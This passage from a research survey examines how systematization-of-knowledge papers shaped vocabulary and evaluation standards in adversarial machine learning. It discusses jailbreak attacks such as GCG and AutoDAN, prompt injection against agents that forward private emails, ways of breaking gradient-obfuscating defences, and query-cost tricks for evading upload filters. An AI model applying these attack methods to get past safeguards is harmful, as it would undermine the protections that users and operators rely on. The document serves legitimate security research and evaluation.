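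Merging the names took a lot of manual work. The team wrote rules for more than 50 clusters of names, for example to keep the general term "gradient-based" from being merged with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a particular gradient-based attack. GCG, which automatically finds a string of text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another way to generate jailbreaks, had 11 names in 259 papers.

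Some of these variants are probably harmless, since anyone can recognise an abbreviation and its full form as the same attack. Readers are less likely to notice when one type covers many different attacks. Sixty of the 507 types each covered at least ten distinct attacks, and the largest, for altered images, covered 126. If two papers report defences against "adversarial perturbations on images", those defences may have been tested against attacks with little in common.

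The audit also tested whether different people sort the same attacks in the same way, a check that many taxonomies lack. Iyer and colleagues arranged the attacks in a grid of four targets and six techniques. Two annotators sorted 115 attacks separately and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Among the 507 finer types, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Researchers who share only the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", rather than a full scheme, would probably agree less often.

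Two of the grid's targets overlap. Iyer and colleagues place no type of attack in the cell for stealing information through indirect injection, yet when they map benchmarks onto the grid, they record InjecAgent and AgentDojo as testing for it. Their rule about actions probably explains the difference. An agent that forwards private emails to an attacker both leaks information and takes an action, so one can reasonably file the attack under either target.

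Such boundary cases are becoming more important. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, attacks that hijack systems and tools rose from 5% to 16% of distinct attacks, while those that bypass safety training fell from 92% to 74%. The three main benchmarks in the audit have no cell in common. Two test injections against agents. The third, HarmBench, tests only whether a model produces harmful output, so a good score on it is not evidence that an agent can safely read email from strangers.

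### Sources or records of the vocabulary

The best argument for SoK papers as a source of the shared vocabulary is that, once terms exist, someone still has to collect them, define them together and say how they relate. Papernot and colleagues did this for the whole data pipeline, and Salem and colleagues did it for privacy attacks. The NIST taxonomy also classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge, much as the 2018 threat model does.

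However, this layout also resembles Biggio and Roli's, which is the one NIST cites as an earlier framework. The two communities also had other places to meet. Biggio and Roli list a 2007 workshop at NIPS (the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS), a 2013 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, and AISec, which held its tenth workshop in 2017.

These meetings didn't produce a common view of the field either. Biggio and Roli complained that many recent papers on deep networks treated 2014 as the start of research on adversarial machine learning and rediscovered what was already well known. Some of the neglected work was their own, which gave them an interest in complaining, but the dates support them. A researcher who doesn't know about the earlier work is unlikely to adopt its terms.

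One could test the influence of SoK papers more directly by counting how often papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cite them, and checking whether they do so for a definition or only in a long list of related work. Zhang counted the works that 16 SoK papers cite, which shows what SoK authors read but doesn't measure who reads SoK papers.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Later researchers have reused Li, Xie and Li's benchmark, but more for its measurements than its terms. Recent papers on membership inference still tend to build on the 2018 game rather than the SoK version. Citations would also miss some influence, since people who learned "white-box" from an SoK paper have no reason to cite it each time they use the word.

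SoK papers seem to have recorded the basic names of attacks much more often than they coined them. The format makes this likely, because researchers have usually named an area's main attacks by the time it is established enough for an SoK paper. SoK authors can still choose among the existing names and define them precisely, which Salem and colleagues did better than Papernot and colleagues. Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection may now be at the stage where this would help most.

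## Whether SoK papers changed evaluation standards

Researchers can agree on what an adaptive attack is and still publish defences without testing them against one. By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a new defence against adversarial examples tested it against adaptive attacks. This practice grew out of three research papers and a benchmark that appeared between 2018 and 2020, none of which is an SoK paper.

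### Defences that hid the gradient

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences had made the gradient useless without making the model much more robust.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 0.32 to 0.33 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack doesn't know which way to go. But raising the pixel to 0.36 does change the rounded value, so adversarial examples still exist. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, the attacker can round as usual when computing the output, and pretend that rounding does nothing when computing the gradient:

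$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The estimate is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For defences that alter the image at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences first run a long optimisation on each image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. For these, they rewrote the problem in different variables so that the attacker didn't have to compute gradients through the optimisation.

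"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested its attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. Some of the seven were designed to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it. Adversarial training alone, one of the two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

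Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a reviewer can look for in a paper's results. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. An attack that can change the image by any amount should always succeed. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is broken.

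### A checklist for authors and reviewers

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into advice for people who build or review defences. They put the text on GitHub and invited other researchers to improve it. Co-author Nicolas Papernot had led the 2018 SoK paper on threat models, and this shared authorship is the closest link between an SoK paper and the new standard.

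The checklist starts with the threat model, because without one no experiment could disprove the claim that a defence works. Researchers proposing a defence should assume that the attacker knows how it works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

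The authors then have to try to break their own defence. Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. Random testing is not enough either, because an attacker will search for failures deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

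Carlini and colleagues thought that tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence were of "very limited utility". Carlini and David Wagner had once run such tests to show that some defences failed even against a weak attacker, but both later discouraged people from citing that work to justify weak tests. Under the same rules, anyone who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the limits its authors stated, for example on the size of the change.

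### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then circumvented 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, although almost all of the teams that proposed them had run their own adaptive attacks. These are the 13 defences that Vassilev and colleagues mention in the NIST taxonomy. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

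The original tests had failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Some authors reused an "adaptive" attack designed for a different defence. Others gave the attack a poor objective. For example, if a defence has a classifier and a detector, the attacker has to fool both. An attack that maximises the sum of the two scores will rank an image that scores 10 against the classifier and −3 against the detector above one that scores 2 against each, even though only the second image fools both. A better optimiser won't help, because the error is in the objective.

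Many of the papers also claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Training a model on examples from a weak attack does not teach it to resist a strong attack.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of this, and concluded that the problem was methodological. The rule that authors should run an adaptive attack had spread in three years, probably because reviewers can easily check whether they ran one, though it is much harder to tell whether they tried hard enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reached the same conclusion four years later about a newer defence, which had very little robustness. The practice has also spread less to neighbouring subjects. Abad and colleagues found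 that only about 58% of the backdoor-defence papers they counted considered an adaptive attacker.

SoK papers came too late to have caused this change. Suya and colleagues' paper on evaluating black-box attacks appeared in 2024, and the SoK paper on testing membership inference against language models in 2025. A small group of people changed the standard by repeatedly breaking other people's defences and publishing the code. Carlini co-wrote all three papers and the 2022 paper that argued for measuring membership inference at low false-positive rates.

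### RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. But a leaderboard needs an automated test, or its organisers would have to design a new attack for every entry. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem by restricting which defences could enter.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Two follow the gradient with different measures of error, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one is a black-box attack that doesn't use the gradient. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. An earlier benchmark had averaged over attacks instead, which can greatly overstate robustness. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. The model's accuracy is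 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%, but an attacker who can choose between the two for each image reduces accuracy to 30%.

The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation on each input. These are roughly the three designs that Athalye and colleagues had broken in 2018. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, but preferred reliable figures for some defences to inflated figures for all. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they look doubtful, and the organisers then run an adaptive attack and invite others to do so. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. AutoAttack had missed very little on the top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 version, leaving 66.58% accuracy compared with 66.56% for the best known attack.

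RobustBench's rules exclude randomized smoothing because it depends on random noise. Li, Xie and Li's SoK paper fills this gap rather well. Its leaderboard gives lower limits on robustness from proofs, while RobustBench gives only upper limits. Some later papers take their baselines from the SoK benchmark, so certified robustness is the area where an SoK paper has the strongest claim to have set standards. But RobustBench is far more prominent. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* also adds a comparison that RobustBench lacks, with models not trained to be robust, so that readers can tell how much accuracy the robust models gave up.

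### Pitfalls in published papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020, published at USENIX Security 2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues measured how often published papers fall short of good practice. They defined ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and agreed well, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

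Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common were unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and data snooping, which affected 73%. Data snooping means training a model with information it wouldn't have in practice, such as malware from after the date when the model was supposedly in use. More than half of the papers had an inappropriate threat model. Only 22% of the problems were discussed in the papers.

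Arp and colleagues also measured how much a pitfall can distort results. Researchers who build detectors of malicious Android apps often collect harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. When Arp and colleagues trained a detector on such a mixture, one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. The detector caught 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google's store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. WikiMIA later had the same flaw, because its two classes of text came from different dates.

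"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed 30 papers for pitfalls and surveyed 135 of their authors about the findings. The 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. Those who replied may have been more sympathetic to the findings than those who did not.

*Dos and Don'ts* organises existing work, tests it and challenges the belief that papers at top conferences are sound, much as an SoK paper does, though it isn't one. Most of the 30 papers it reviews use machine learning to catch attackers, so its findings apply less to research on attacks against models. Sommer and Paxson had raised several of the same problems for intrusion detection in their 2010 SoK paper, including poor data, the burden of false alarms and missing threat models. The survey found these problems still common ten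 years later, so their warning had evidently not been enough.

Arp and two of his co-authors later joined a larger team for a sequel on language models, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). The team examined all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and only 15.7% of the pitfalls present were discussed in the papers. This doesn't prove that standards fell after 2022, because the list of pitfalls had changed and some of the new ones are hard to avoid. For example, a researcher may report that an attack works on "ChatGPT" without giving the exact version. Evertz and colleagues showed that resistance to jailbreaks can differ between versions with the same name, so nobody can repeat such a test. Companies also withdraw old versions, after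 which even the original researcher can't repeat it.

### Why language models are harder to test

In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that the move to language models had made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Progress had been slow even on the clearly defined problem of small changes to images, and they wrote that another decade of work on language models might produce little.

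A program can check an attack on an image classifier by measuring the change to the image and comparing the classifier's label with the correct one. Checking a jailbreak requires deciding whether the response is harmful, and researchers usually leave that decision to another language model. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, includes 13 such judges from earlier work. Two papers that use different judges may report different success rates for the same responses.

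Since a jailbreaker may rewrite the entire prompt, researchers can't make attacks comparable by limiting the size of the change. They can limit the attacker's effort instead, but they don't agree on how to measure it. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling responses to it. One attack may take hours to find a prompt that works on the first try, while another tries thousands of trivial variations of a prompt. Which is easier to carry out depends on whether the target's owner will notice thousands of attempts.

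Simple bugs also affect results. Some attacks search for sequences of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and end up with sequences that no typed text could produce. Filters in other toolboxes let some of these through. Correcting this and other token-handling errors raised the success rate of one attack by up to 28% on some models, with no change to the attack.

Most of the attacks in Wang, Ji and colleagues' SoK paper on guardrails were also too weak by the standard of the 2019 checklist, because they didn't adapt to the guardrail.

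### Equal running time after 2024

Suya and colleagues recommended giving attacks equal running time and found that this changed some of the results. If other researchers adopted this recommendation, papers on black-box attacks from 2025 and 2026 should follow it. The papers below are examples, not a systematic sample.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) compares black-box attacks under a limit of 20,000 queries per image. This limit makes sense if the target's owner counts queries, but it ignores the attacker's own computing time. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports both the queries and the time per image for every method. One version of the new attack is 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack, and adding an extra form of guidance roughly doubles its time. The comparison doesn't establish how well the faster attacks would do if they ran for as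 long as the slower ones.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, questioned the use of query counts to measure an attack's efficiency. Most attacks in the literature count every query equally. On a website that bans people for uploading forbidden pictures, a query that the filter flags hurts the attacker far more than one that it accepts. Suppose a flagged query counts 100 times as much. An attack with 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, then has a weighted total of 500 + 50,000 = 50,500. An attack with 2,000 queries, 5% of them flagged, has a total of 1,900 + 10,000 = 11,900, less than a quarter of the first attack's total despite using twice as many queries. Salmani and colleagues adapted existing attacks to take this difference into account, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

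So some researchers do think carefully about the resources an attack needs, but there's little sign that they got the idea from an SoK paper. *AdversariaLLM* comes closest to what Suya and colleagues wanted, since it records time and computation for every attack. But it credits an attack paper for the measure of time and doesn't cite Suya and colleagues.

### Fair member splits in 2026

Researchers have followed the advice on membership inference more often. Meeus and colleagues urged them to assign members and non-members at random, or at least to check that a classifier without access to the model can't tell the two groups apart. Four of the five papers in the table below, all from 2026, did one or both.

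Two of the five papers appear here for the first time. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. It examines whether a record of those choices reveals the training data. It draws members (texts used in training) and non-members from a common pool of documents and checks for differences in surface wording. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) attack commercial models that return only text. They prompt the model many times for the next word and use the answers to estimate the probability it assigns to the actual next word.

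| Paper | Members and non-members | Whose criticism it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | before and after one point in a shuffled training sequence | mainly Das and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues on one point |
| Banaei and colleagues | coin flip within matched pairs | Meeus and colleagues and a position paper, also Das and colleagues |
| Shi and colleagues | matched by wording, and by date and quality where possible | Das and colleagues |
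| *When Routing Reveals Membership* | common pool | Das and colleagues |
| Niu and colleagues | WikiMIA, MIMIR and WikiMIA-25 | |

Banaei and colleagues are the clearest case of researchers following advice from an SoK paper. They assign membership at random, and cite Meeus and colleagues and a position paper from the same conference as the reason. The others rely more on Das and colleagues, who published their criticism at the same time in a paper that is not an SoK paper. Das and colleagues showed that classifiers without access to the model could beat the best published attacks, which was the more memorable result. Researchers might well have changed their methods without an SoK paper on the subject.

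The older test sets are still in use. Shi and colleagues reviewed eight earlier benchmarks and found only one that explicitly aligned its members with its non-members. It aligned them by meaning, while most attacks respond to exact wording. Niu and colleagues describe WikiMIA, MIMIR and WikiMIA-25 as standard benchmarks. At best, their attack found 57.8% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate. That easily beats earlier black-box attacks but is far below the 94.7% that Das and colleagues reached without any model. The attack may detect memorisation, but its WikiMIA scores can't show that it does.

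Their average of 42.0% on three commercial models comes from a WikiMIA-25 sample of 120 members and 120 non-members. At that size, a 5% false-positive rate means about six non-member texts, so a few unusual ones could shift the threshold and the result.

### Stricter tests for defences than for attacks

The standards that spread fastest concern defences. There is no equally well-known rule for attacks, and authors can still publish a new attack that beats an older one that was given less information or computing time. In the 2026 paper on incentives for defence research, Zhang similarly argues that defences face stricter tests than attacks.

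Part of this difference is unavoidable because, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out, an attacker needs only one success to show that a defence can be bypassed, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A reviewer therefore applies the same logic when accepting an attack that breaks one system and rejecting a defence that one attack gets past.

The stricter tests have also been useful. All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had passed peer review at leading conferences, and looser tests would have let more like them through. But strict reviewers can also reject good ideas. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* notes that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed the ideas behind adversarial training before others revisited them with more care. Stricter tests for attacks, such as equal knowledge, equal running time and fair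 member splits, would reduce the imbalance without bringing back false defences. SoK authors have made some of the best proposals for such tests.

To measure the imbalance, Zhang classified the papers cited by 16 SoK papers on AI security and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The table breaks these counts down by source, and the row for other sources is the total minus the two groups of venues.

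| Papers counted | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| From security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| From AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| From other sources | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All, with duplicates | 787 | 555 | 1.42 |
| With duplicates, without Suya and colleagues | | | 1.12 |
| With duplicates, without Li, Xie and Li | | | 1.95 |

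The overall ratio of attack to defence citations, 1.42, depends heavily on two of the 16 papers. Leaving out Suya and colleagues' review of attacks lowers it to 1.12, so that paper must account for at least 160 of the 787 attack citations. Leaving out Li, Xie and Li's review of certified defences raises it to 1.95, so that paper must account for at least 150 of the 555 defence citations. Leaving out both gives a ratio of roughly 1.5. Attack citations outnumber defence citations in every case, but the size of the lead depends mostly on which SoK papers are in the sample.

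Removing duplicates cuts 143 attack citations but only 37 defence citations, because SoK papers repeatedly cite the same attacks. Counting each paper once is the right choice for estimating how much research exists, and it gives a smaller imbalance between attacks and defences.

Counting SoK papers instead of citations prevents one long bibliography from dominating. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 cite more attacks than defences, but the table in the same paper shows 12. This small difference matters because, if each SoK paper were equally likely to lean either way, at least 12 of 16 would lean towards attacks about 4% of the time, and at least 11 about 11% of the time. Even the 4% figure would be modest evidence, since the 16 papers were not chosen at random.

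Among the cited papers from security venues, attacks outnumber defences by more than two to one, while among those from AI venues the numbers are nearly equal. This may be because security reviewers are harder on defences, but it could equally be because security researchers prefer to work on attacks, or because SoK authors, who mostly write for security venues, know the attacks published there better than the defences.

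The counts support the claim that these 16 SoK papers cite more attacks than defences, especially from security venues. They can't show that reviewers treat defences more strictly, because they include no rejected papers. A conference could test that by publishing how many attack and defence papers it received and accepted each year, and how often reviewers cited weak evaluation as the reason for rejection.
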